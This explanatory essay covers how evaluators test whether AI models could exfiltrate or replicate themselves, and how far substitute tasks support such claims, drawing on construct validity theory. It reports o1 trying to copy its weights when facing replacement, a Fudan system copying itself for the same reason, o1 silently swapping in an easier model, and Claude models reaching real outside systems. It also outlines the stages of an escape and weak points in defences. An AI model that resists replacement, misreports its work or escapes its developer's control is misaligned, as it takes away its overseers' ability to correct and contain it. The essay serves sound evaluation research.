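# Substitute tasks in dangerous-capability evaluations: does deploying another model's weights show that an AI could exfiltrate itself?

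## Self-exfiltration and why evaluators test something else

An AI model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights to a machine that its developer does not control. AI developers and outside testers look for this ability in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, ideally before release, whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or finding security holes in software. Evaluators seldom test self-exfiltration directly. They usually give the model a related task, often installing and running a different model that anyone can download, and infer from the result whether it could exfiltrate itself.

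### The parts of a running model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. The developer stores them in one or more files, and anyone who has those files and enough of the right hardware can run the model. Running it privately also avoids the monitoring and account bans that the developer applies to its own service. RAND, a research institute that has studied how to protect weights, writes that someone who stole the weights would gain "the nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

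A model's weights must be loaded into memory before the model can run. An inference server is software that loads them, usually into the memory of specialised chips called GPUs, and answers requests with the model's output. Most customers of a commercial model reach it through an API, an interface that carries their text to the developer's inference server and brings text back. To take actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, a model also needs a scaffold, also called a harness. The scaffold is the software, prompts, tools and limits that turn the model's output into actions and feed the results back to it over many steps. A model and its scaffold together make an agent.

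These parts usually sit on different computers, which affects what a test can show. A comment under the 2026 forum post *But have the weights left the server* distinguishes three machines: the inference server, which holds the weights; a second that runs the agent's loop; and a third where the agent's commands take effect. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it is supposed to work) may therefore still have no access to its own weights. The commenter adds that developers guard the inference server closely, partly by limiting how much data can leave it, and concludes that self-exfiltration is much harder than a sandbox escape. The evidence for this layout is thin, since OpenAI had described something similar for its earlier model o1 and the rest is what the participants take to be normal practice. But the layout is plausible, and it fits the commercial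 interest of companies whose main asset is their models' weights.

Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the scaffold could be copied to an outside machine without the weights. With stolen credentials, that copy could keep sending requests to the developer's inference server. This would be a serious breach but not self-exfiltration, because the weights would stay where they were and the developer could still cut the connection once it noticed.

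### Leike's argument and the stages of an escape

The case for treating self-exfiltration as a question of its own comes from Jan Leike's *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), a post that Leike wrote while working at OpenAI. Leike divided all models into those under their developer's control and those outside it. A developer controls a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. A controlled model can still do damage, by accident or through misuse, but the developer can stop it after noticing and so put a limit on the harm. Once a copy runs on somebody else's server that limit is gone. The server's owner may not answer or cooperate, and copies are so easy to make and so hard to find that Leike thought the loss was probably irreversible. (The argument applies to proprietary models. A model whose developer publishes the weights is out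 of anyone's control from the day of release.)

Leike also tied the ability to the particular defences around the weights. For example, the more employees have direct access to the weights, the easier it may be for a model to get one of them to help. So Leike wanted evaluators to measure whether a model could persuade the lab's real engineers and find flaws in the software that protects its servers. On this view, the same model might be able to exfiltrate itself from one company but not from another.

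Self-replication is a related idea with different boundaries. It means that an agent produces a working copy of its own weights and scaffold on another machine, which could in principle happen entirely inside the developer's network. Self-exfiltration requires the weights to get outside, but a stolen file that nobody has yet loaded already counts. The scenario that worries people combines the two, and it has roughly five stages:

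1. Reach the weights, by gaining access to wherever the developer keeps them.
2. Move them out, past whatever limits the developer has set on outgoing data.
3. Obtain hardware, meaning an outside machine with enough GPU memory and some way of paying for it.
4. Run them, by installing an inference server, loading the weights and attaching a scaffold so that the copy can act.
5. Keep running, through restarts, unpaid bills and attempts to shut the copy down.

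Leike reasoned that the skills needed after an escape, commonly called autonomous replication and adaptation, should be easier than the escape itself, because far more people have them than could steal a leading lab's weights. The model only has to install and debug existing inference code, which doesn't require it to be good at machine-learning research. If the escape is indeed harder, the task that evaluators most often use, installing a model on a server, belongs to the easier part of the problem.

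However, the number of people who can do a task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. A model could be very good at finding software flaws and still fail partway through a week of routine server administration, which would reverse Leike's ranking. Evaluators can reasonably start by assuming the ranking holds, but they need to check it against each new model.

### Obstacles to a direct test

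To watch a model copy its own weights, an outside evaluator would need the weights to be stored somewhere the model could reach, which developers almost never allow. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as black-box access, in which evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot examine its internals. Time is also short. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies are cautious partly because the weights could be stolen. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have much deeper access, and they suggest interfaces that would let outsiders study a model's internals without obtaining its parameters. Such interfaces would improve many evaluations, but they would not help test self-exfiltration,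 because the model would still have no weights file to copy.

When an evaluator tests a model through an API, the agent's commands run on the evaluator's machine while the weights stay in the developer's data centre, and the only channel between them carries text. The model cannot copy its own weights without a real break-in at the developer. For this reason, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had Claude and GPT models copy the weights of Qwen, a publicly available model, instead of their own.

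The developer has the weights and could run the direct test itself. To do it properly, it would have to put them within reach of an agent told to take them. By Leike's reasoning, it would also have to leave the real defences in place, since beating a mock-up shows only that the model can beat the mock-up. If the model succeeded, the developer might be unable to undo the result. The developer could instead let the agent copy the real weights between machines on a network cut off from the outside world. That would be much safer, but the agent would face few of the obstacles that make the first two stages hard.

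Recent accidents give some support to this worry. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models also got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts publicly available models, during testing.

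Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its four cases had goals beyond the exercise they had been set. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, and one broke off its attack once it realised that its target was real. But the cases show that the containment around a realistic test can fail through an ordinary mistake, and that the developer may be slow to find out. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January that came to light only after staff assembled further transcripts in August. If a model had copied out its weights, a similar delay would leave the copy undetected for about seven months.

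### The 2023 report on autonomous replication

The practice of testing a related task instead of self-exfiltration goes back to ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR. In 2023 it published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, its first public report on whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. The group built four simple agents on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, with scaffolds that let the models run code, read and write files and browse the web through a text-only interface. It gave the agents 12 tasks. The easiest was to search a file system for a password, and the hardest was to retrain a small public model to handle longer texts.

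One of the 12 tasks, a direct precursor of today's substitute tasks, required the agent to set up GPT-J, a publicly available language model, on a rented Amazon server. ARC Evals supplied the account, and the agent had to configure the machine, install the necessary software and write some simple code. Other tasks covered related parts of the problem, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, writing a new agent that used OpenAI's API, and writing a script to restart an agent whenever its machine restarted. A phishing task, in which the experimenters played the victim, tested whether an agent could trick a person into giving up login details. No task required an agent to find or move its own weights. The evidence therefore mainly concerned the last three of the five stages, and even in those stages the evaluators provided some of what a model would have to get for itself in a real escape.

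The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. In the phishing task, for example, an agent researched the wrong person of the same name and then got stuck clicking the wrong element on a hosting company's page. Those scores are long out of date. The best agent that Air and colleagues tested in 2026 got a far larger model than GPT-J running in most of its attempts. The reasoning behind the task list is less dated. ARC Evals chose the tasks so that an agent would be unlikely to manage autonomous replication unless it could do almost all of them. The tasks are therefore something like necessary conditions, and widespread failure is evidence that an agent lacks the ability. Success on all 12 would remove that evidence but wouldn't show that an agent could replicate in the wild, and success on a single task, such as the GPT-J one, would show even less.

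ARC Evals cautioned against treating its agents' failures as a firm upper bound on the models' abilities, which it did not think the agents fully captured. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released completed three more of the tasks than an earlier version, after fine-tuning (further training) that had not been aimed at replication. ARC Evals wrote in the full report that the tests could not rule out that agents in the near future would be able to replicate. Beth Barnes, whose team did the work, had called the testing in an earlier round in March 2023 "insufficient for many reasons" and noted that models already succeeded at several components of a task they could not complete as a whole.

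In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals explained that humans supervised every run, approved each action during web browsing and stopped the agent before it could deal with anyone who had not consented. It also considered whether an agent might hide harmful actions from its supervisors. It judged that the agents of 2023 were not capable enough to do this, but said that this might change.

### Could it, and would it?

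Testing whether a model can exfiltrate itself (capability) requires a different experiment from testing whether it would try (propensity). To study propensity, the evaluator puts the model in a situation with some temptation or pressure and watches what it does unprompted. OpenAI's documentation for o1, which Simon Willison quoted in *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), describes one such test. The model came across memos saying that it was misaligned and that a new model would replace it, and in 2% of cases it tried to copy what the test presented as its weights. Such a figure depends heavily on the situation the evaluator has invented, and it is little evidence of whether the attempt would have worked against a real company's defences.

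In a capability test, the evaluator tells the agent what to do and sees whether it can. Leike stressed that a model might have the ability and never use it, but the developer's safety then depends on the model's good behaviour, and Leike thought the developer should have to prove that it can rely on this. Misuse is another reason to test ability first, because a person could order a perfectly obedient model to exfiltrate its own weights. A refusal is evidence about the model's propensities, so an evaluator who records it as a failure will underestimate what the model can do.

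Suppose an evaluator connects a commercial model to a scaffold, gives the agent a rented server with suitable GPUs, and asks it to get another company's publicly available model running there. The agent downloads the weights, installs an inference server, works through a few error messages, and after an hour or so receives a sensible answer to a test question. The evaluator paid for the hardware, the other company gives its weights away, and the agent's own weights never left its developer's data centre. What has the evaluator learned about whether the commercial model could exfiltrate itself?

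## Stating the claim and testing it with construct validity theory

That depends on what the evaluator means by "exfiltrate itself". People use this phrase, and looser ones such as "escape" and "self-replicate", for at least four different events. The result on the rented server is strong evidence for one of them and almost no evidence for another. So the evaluator should first write down the claim, preferably before choosing the task. The ability that the claim describes is the target capability. A task that tests something else in its place, as in this example, is a substitute task.

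### Four claims about escape

Most people worry about weight theft, in which a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) takes its own weights out of the developer's systems. Deploying another model is a distant substitute for this. To steal its weights, a model has to reach them and get them past the developer's defences. The agent on the rented server did neither, because anyone can download the payload model (the model whose weights the agent copied in the test). It showed only some of the skills that would be useful after a theft, and a model could commit the theft without them.

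An open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, can copy itself without stealing anything. It has to find a machine, download its own files, install an inference server and attach a scaffold. Deploying any other public model takes much the same steps, so it is a close substitute for self-copying. The substitute is often unnecessary, though, because the evaluator also has the weights and can let the model copy itself on an isolated network. One good reason to use another model's weights would be that the model under test is too large for the hardware the evaluator can afford.

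An agent could also run a different model as a stand-in for itself. For example, an agent about to lose access to the commercial model that powers it might install a public model with a scaffold and instructions to carry on the work. The original model would no longer play any part, but the stand-in would continue to act on a machine outside the developer's control. In this case the deployment task directly tests the target capability, and the evaluator mainly has to ask whether the test conditions were realistic. The larger uncertainty is how much harm the stand-in could do afterwards, because that depends on its own abilities, and one sensible answer to a test question is little evidence of those.

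Finally, agents could run without authorisation inside the developer's own systems, in which case no weights leave. An agent might start extra copies of the model on company hardware, or give existing copies work that nobody approved. The company's inference servers already have the weights in memory, so the agent would not have to install anything. It would need permission to start jobs or send requests, and spare capacity whose use nobody checks closely. Skill at deploying a public model matters little here, because an agent that lacked it completely could still misuse a server that the company's engineers had set up.

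Leike tied the ability to steal weights to particular defences, so a claim about theft has to name the developer as well as the model. It should also specify the scaffold, the agent's initial access, the resources it receives, the time limit and the success rate that would count. One complete version might be that this model, in this scaffold, working as an ordinary coding agent in company X's network, could copy its weights to an outside machine within a week in at least one attempt in ten. An outside evaluator cannot test that claim directly, and it is better to discover this before running an easier task.

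A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement, as *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper distinguishes criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly, from constructs, which are abstract and can be assessed only through indicators. For example, the share of questions from a certain algebra textbook that a system answers correctly is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Math Olympiad. Claiming that it can answer the textbook questions goes modestly beyond that result, and claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further. The paper also advises evaluators to notice when an inference from one criterion to another relies on a construct.

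Weight theft fits this scheme awkwardly. Like a criterion, it could in principle be observed, but nobody can safely collect the observations. Evaluators therefore rely on a construct. They infer from the agent's deployment of a public model that it is good at long stretches of autonomous technical work, and from that ability that it could steal its own weights. Both inferences need support. The stand-in claim doesn't require this construct, at least for servers and payloads like those in the test.

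### Substitute tests in psychology

Psychologists have debated this kind of inference for decades because they also want to measure things they cannot observe. The evaluator needs what they call construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the stated ability. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the classic account of this idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

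Cronbach and Meehl started from easier cases, including the substitution of one test for another. Suppose a school wants to replace spelling dictation with a multiple-choice test. It can give both to the same pupils and compute the correlation, which they called concurrent validation. They held that evidence for one test carries over to the other only if the two correlate so highly that hardly any reliable variation in either is independent of the other. An evaluator interested in weight theft cannot run this study, because nobody has a collection of models with known rates of successful theft to use in place of the dictation scores.

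Content validation is another easy case. The tester defines the whole range of relevant tasks and samples from it systematically. This works well for the stand-in claim because an evaluator can list public models, types of server and common faults, and draw test cases from the list. It fails for weight theft as long as the sample includes no tasks from the stages where the agent gains access to the weights and moves them out.

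Construct validation is for situations in which neither method is fully adequate. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation could have other explanations. X might measure academic ambition, for example. So the psychologist collects more results, and finds that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The weak correlations are as useful as the strong ones, because a test of ambition should have correlated with social class and vocational aims.

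Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct a nomological network. Its laws, or in psychology rough regularities, connect the construct to other constructs and at some points to things people can observe. Without any link to observation, a theory about the test is empty, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that "rationalization is not construct validation". Successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour support a claim of construct validity more strongly than several predictions about similar ones.

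An evaluator can build a small network of this kind around the deployment task. If the scores reflect general skill at autonomous technical work, agents that deploy well should also do well at other long jobs, such as moving a database between servers. They should still succeed when the payload is an obscure model with poor documentation, and their success should not depend much on how many tutorials about the usual payload appeared in the training data. If their success rate drops sharply with the obscure payload, the original scores probably reflected familiarity with the usual procedure.

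Correlations across AI models need more caution than correlations across people. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that scores on an intelligence test should rise with children's age, but that an item correlating .95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect. Release date is the equivalent of age for AI models. Newer models tend to be better at most technical tasks, so deployment scores would probably correlate with hacking scores over two years of releases even if the underlying skills were quite separate. A more informative comparison would take models of similar general strength and check whether those better at deployment are also better at getting past defences.

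Cronbach and Meehl thought that, in favourable cases, a tester could put bounds on how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least .40² = 16% of the reliable variation is irrelevant. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that does require some creativity, .60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%. Psychologists have mostly ignored this advice. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers quantify construct validity and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. AI evaluators have far fewer test-takers, so they are unlikely to get useful numbers soon. But they can still use the same reasoning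 by finding something that deployment scores shouldn't depend on and checking whether the scores depend on it.

Failed predictions from the network are hard to interpret as well. Cronbach and Meehl saw three possible explanations for them: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is mistaken, or the experiment was poor. For example, a model might fail to deploy a public model in the test but later break into a well-defended system. Deployment may be a bad measure of general technical skill. There may be no general skill, only separate skills in server administration and in finding security flaws. Or the test server may have had a faulty network connection.

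*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses a real case with the same structure. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers built models to predict events in young people's lives. All the models did badly, which led researchers to consider whether life outcomes might be unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that nobody can draw that conclusion before ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as a small sample or missing predictors. Similarly, an evaluator who sees an agent fail has to rule out other explanations before reporting that the model lacks the ability.

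### Scores that are too high or too low

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two general threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores partly reflect something other than the construct. This can make a test too hard, as when poor readers lose marks in a subject they know well because the questions are difficult to read. It can also make a test too easy, as when a pupil taking a reading test already knows the passage.

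Messick believed that both threats are present in every assessment, and both are easy to find when the rented-server test is used to measure weight theft. The test leaves out the theft itself. It is too easy because the evaluator paid for the hardware and popular public models come with instructions written for beginners. It might also be too hard for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, for example if the scaffold cuts off long error messages. These errors do not reliably cancel out, so an evaluator who knows that the test is too easy in one respect and too hard in another still doesn't know whether the final score is too high or too low.

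Whether an influence on a test result is irrelevant depends on the claim being tested. Messick's example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. Familiarity with popular inference software is similar. An agent installing a stand-in would choose a well-documented model and software, so an evaluator testing for that ability should include this familiarity in what they measure. But a closed model's weights may run only on its developer's private software, so success that depends on public tutorials could be misleading as evidence for a claim about weight theft.

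### Borsboom's objection

Cronbach, Meehl and Messick all took validity to concern what people infer from a score. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected this. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They considered correlations with other attributes secondary and argued that researchers should study how the attribute affects what happens in the test.

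A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. The rented-server test does not meet it if Leike is right that the ability to steal one's own weights is a relation between a model and a set of defences, much as the ability to open a door is a relation between a key and a lock. A developer could then remove the ability by changing who and what can reach the weights, without changing the model's deployment score. By Borsboom's definition, the test would be invalid as a measure of weight theft, no matter how many correlations the evaluator found.

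The substitute task works better as a measure of something narrower, such as skill at getting unfamiliar software to work. That skill plausibly affects the score, because a more skilled agent recovers from more errors and so finishes more runs. The evaluator can check this by reading the transcripts to see where runs succeed and fail. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this kind of check, which they called studies of process. In one of their examples, a US Navy aptitude test that supposedly measured a single ability turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

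Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009) pressed the objection harder in a later chapter, *The end of construct validity*, which argued that construct validity theory has absurd consequences. For example, chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If validity depends on how well the available evidence supports an interpretation, then an instrument for measuring phlogiston could have been valid until chemists refuted the theory. It seems more natural to conclude that the instrument never measured phlogiston.

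This is a good argument about what "valid" means, but the definition leaves little room for degrees, and most tests of dangerous capabilities would probably fail it for the capabilities people care about most. A developer who must soon decide what to do with a model will find a chain of stated assumptions, each with some evidence, more useful than a verdict of invalidity. The two camps are also closer than the dispute suggests. Ramminger and Jacobs note in *Primacy of theory?* that both regard validity as a criterion for successful measurement. It makes sense to write the argument out in steps and ask Borsboom's question of the doubtful ones, which is whether the score would have been different if the target capability were different.

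### Validity in AI benchmarks

AI researchers have only recently begun to apply these ideas widely. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic check so far, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

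Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon that their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% included artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations. In 27.0%, the makers chose at least some test items because they were easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

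These figures are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement after correcting for chance was only .524, where 1 would be perfect. The sample also consists of conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many dangerous-capability evaluations. The review shows that the field in which most evaluators trained has habitually been careless about drawing claims from scores, but it doesn't show that those evaluations have the same faults.

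Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and suggest using them early in benchmark design. They also suggest publishing the completed checklist, with an explanation for every item the makers skipped. The table applies each recommendation to a test in which an agent deploys another model.

| Recommendation | What the evaluator would do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State which of the four claims the test addresses and which stages it leaves out, and score separate stages separately |
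| Measure only the phenomenon | Count the runs that failed because of a faulty tool or a required output format, and check any automatic grader against human judgement |
| Choose representative tasks | Draw payload models, servers and faults from a defined range instead of taking the easiest to set up |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | If the task comes from an older evaluation, explain what has changed and compare results on both versions |
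| Prepare for contamination | Keep some configurations private, and find out whether solutions to the task are already public |
| Use statistics | Give the number of runs and an interval around the success rate |
| Analyse errors | Read the failed runs and sort them by cause |
| Justify validity | Explain why success at this task is evidence of the target capability, and compare it with other tests of that capability |

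Their worked example is GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, although models did noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original ones were in their training data. They are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of general logical reasoning. Deployment tests also make it easy to go from describing the task to claiming a broader ability.

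This is no reason to discard the test. Salaudeen and colleagues object to dismissing a benchmark for failing to support the most ambitious claim made for it, since the same scores may support a more modest one. The practical problem is to find out how strong a claim the evidence supports.

### From "it deployed another model" to "it could exfiltrate itself"

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a method for this. The tester writes out the reasoning from a performance to a decision as a chain of inferences, each starting from the conclusion of the one before, and then looks for evidence for each inference. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, lists four inferences. Scoring turns an observation into a score. Generalisation treats the score as a reflection of performance across the test setting. Extrapolation treats it as a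 reflection of performance in the real world. The final inference applies the result to a decision. The guide recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the logic of an evaluation argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference the evaluator wants to draw. The measurement and the assumptions together have to imply the inference. If they do not, the evaluator has left out an assumption or claimed too much. To write the argument, the evaluator states the inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

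Suppose the evaluator repeats the test on the rented server ten times and the agent succeeds eight times. The claim to examine is that the commercial model could steal its own weights from its developer and run them elsewhere.

#### Scoring

The evaluator counted a run as a success when the new server gave a sensible answer to a test question. This rule is too loose, because the agent might have installed a much smaller model than the one requested, or connected the server to a commercial service that supplied the answers. To support the score, the evaluator can compare the files with the published originals, disconnect the machine from the internet and ask a new question. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on tests that use simulations, mentions the choice and training of raters as evidence for this link. In a deployment test, two people could read the same transcripts independently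 and compare their verdicts.

The score would overstate the model's ability if a human helped during the run or if the automatic grader passed servers that were not working, and understate it if the evaluator counted refusals among the two failures.

#### Generalisation

Next, the evaluator wants to infer from ten runs what the agent can generally do in tests of this type. Some of the uncertainty in this step is statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the empirical error, a model's average error on the items actually tested, from the expected error, its average error over all the items that could have come up. The empirical error here is 2/10, or 20%. This is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test items are independent of the model (for instance, if the developer did not train on them), if they are drawn independently from the same population, and if there are enough of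 them. Ten runs are few, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 44% to 97%.

Even that interval assumes that the ten runs sample the right population. If every run used the same payload on the same type of server, the figure describes only that configuration. The evaluator could support a broader claim with runs that use other payload models, other inference software and deliberately introduced faults. The link fails if the success rate drops sharply in those runs.

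An evaluator needs fewer successes to show that an AI could exfiltrate itself than to show that it usually would. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which repeated trials showed that the models only rarely produced their highest-scoring responses. The models were able to do the tasks but unlikely to. An agent that rarely succeeds may still exfiltrate itself if it can try again after each failure, but it may not if a clumsy first attempt would alert the security team.

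#### Extrapolation

This link carries most of the weight. To get from "deploys public models in tests" to "could steal its own weights and run them", the evaluator has to assume at least the following:

- The agent could reach the place where the developer stores the weights.
- It could move a very large file past the limits on outgoing data.
- It could find and pay for suitable hardware without the evaluator's account.
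- Its own weights would be about as easy to run as the payload's.
- It could do all of this in one continuous effort.

The eight successes are no evidence for the first three assumptions. They offer some support for the fourth, though how much depends on how the two sets of weights differ. They are weak evidence for the fifth, since the agent completed only a short part of the sequence.

Support has to come from other tests. The developer could set an agent to attack a faithful copy of its defences, with worthless files in place of the weights, and test separately whether an agent can get a file as large as the weights past the data limits. Open-weight models can partly replace the missing dictation scores. An evaluator can have each one deploy its own weights and another model's, and see whether the two results agree. This would help test the fourth assumption, but not whether an agent could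 steal weights, because nobody guards the weights of an open model.

A single fact about the developer's network can determine whether an agent could exfiltrate itself. If the machine that runs the agent's commands has no route to the inference server, and the agent cannot create one, the claim is false no matter how good the agent is at installing software. But if an employee has left a copy of the weights in an ordinary shared folder, even a mediocre agent might manage the theft.

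If the evaluator finds no independent evidence for the first two assumptions, the argument for weight theft can go no further, and the evaluator should narrow the conclusion. The ten runs do support the claim that, given a paid server and a public download, this agent can install and run a model of this size in most attempts. Only a few realistic complications, such as obtaining the server and keeping it running, separate this from the stand-in claim.

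#### Decision

Even if an evaluator's conclusion holds up, a decision based on it can be unwise, so deciding what to do takes a different kind of argument. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, maintains that testers have confused two concerns by using the word validity for both. One is whether the evidence supports a certain interpretation of a score, and the other is whether it supports a certain use.

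Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the higher class have significantly more obligations. A regulator or developer who relies on a deployment test should be able to state the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a precaution imposes little burden, such as a tighter limit on outgoing data, weak evidence of danger may be enough to justify it. The same evidence would be a poor reason to delay a release for months, and two or three failed attempts at the deployment test would be a very poor reason to relax the protection of the weights.

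The decision also has to fit the claim that the evidence supports. Stronger security for the weights is a reasonable response to evidence of weight theft, but it would not stop an agent from installing somebody else's model on a rented machine. A developer worried about that would do better to limit what its agents can buy and which outside machines they can reach.

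## What changes when the copied weights belong to another model

Most deployment tests use a public model as the payload, but two research groups have also had models copy their own weights. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the earlier test. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they compared it with three older suites, which they argued had covered many of the skills behind self-replication but included no task that required a system to copy itself.

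### Payloads in the older suites

Pan and colleagues divide replication into four milestones: getting access to a machine, transferring the files, installing the model, and starting an agent that uses it. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Step | ARC Evals (now METR) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Fudan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get access to a machine | Amazon account | Bitcoin wallet | Google Cloud account | Login service built for the test |
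| Transfer and run a model | GPT-J | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | The system's own model |
| Transfer agent software | Yes | No | natbot, a public web-browsing agent | The system's own scaffold |
| Start an agent | One that the tested agent writes | No | natbot | The system's own scaffold |
| Answer outside requests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison favors the older suites, because a suite gets credit for a step if any of its tasks covers that step. For example, DeepMind's column has no gaps, but DeepMind's agents installed Mistral-7B in one task and adapted natbot in another, where a model was already in place. OpenAI's agents had to start an inference server for Mistral-7B and, in a separate task, write a web server that gave access to a language model. The versions of o1 that OpenAI tested passed neither task.

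OpenAI rejected some of o1's runs that looked successful. According to the explanation Pan and colleagues quote, in several of these runs o1 had silently used an easier model in place of Mistral-7B. A test that accepts any sensible answer would not detect the substitution.

None of the four tests required a model to gain access to guarded weights, and the comparison has no row for this step. GPT-J and Mistral-7B are free to download, and the Fudan systems had their own weights in an ordinary folder. ARC Evals had stated that its concept of autonomous replication did not require a model to exfiltrate its weights from its developer.

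Pan and colleagues also discuss an Anthropic task that involves no weights. The agent has to write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, which relies on a commercial model's API for its intelligence. The worm would stop working as soon as the company providing the API blocked its requests. A worm that carries a model's weights could continue without the company, which is why Pan and colleagues wanted the full model to move.

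They had another reason to insist on an exact copy. A replica of a system that can replicate itself should be able to do it again, but they thought a weaker public model could not. This was reasonable for models like Mistral-7B, but it depends on how capable the installed model is, and a public model from 2026 may be capable enough.

### The Fudan test of self-copying

In the Fudan test, a system succeeded if it created "a running, separated copy of itself" that had the same functions and did not depend on the original. Pan and colleagues built 32 systems by combining the same scaffold with 32 different models. They chose models with published weights so that the copy would not rely on a company's API.

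Each system had ten attempts. It started in a container, an isolated software environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and had to request a second container from a login service using the address and login details in the prompt. The new container had one GPU with 80 GB of memory but only basic software, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the list that came with the system. An attempt succeeded if the model and its agent were both running in the new container and answered a greeting. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes, mainly because larger files take longer to transfer.

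Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, though the paper's discussion gives the number as nine. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

These systems had a lot of help with access. Both containers were on the same physical server, so no data had to leave it. The researchers treated obtaining hardware as a separate ability and supplied hardware to any system that used the login details correctly. The folder each system had to copy also contained a script for starting its model. The system still had to find and run the right script, fix whatever was missing and start the agent, but it did not have to work out from scratch how to serve the model.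 In this respect, it may have been easier for a system to copy itself than to install Mistral-7B on an empty server.

The results are good evidence that some open-weight models could copy themselves in early 2025 if somebody gave them a machine. They are almost no evidence that a closed model could steal its own weights, because the copied files were unprotected. Pan and colleagues use the word "self-exfiltration" for a follow-up trial in which a system facing replacement copied itself to another server without explicit instructions to replicate. But the researchers controlled both machines, so "self-replication" is more accurate.

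### The Palisade Research test

In the 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, agents had to break into the machine they copied a model to. Each run had two containers on an isolated network. The agent worked in one, and the other ran a web application with a security flaw that the researchers had built in. The prompt named the target but did not describe the flaw. After breaking in, the agent had to find login details, copy a model and its scaffold across, and start an inference server. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

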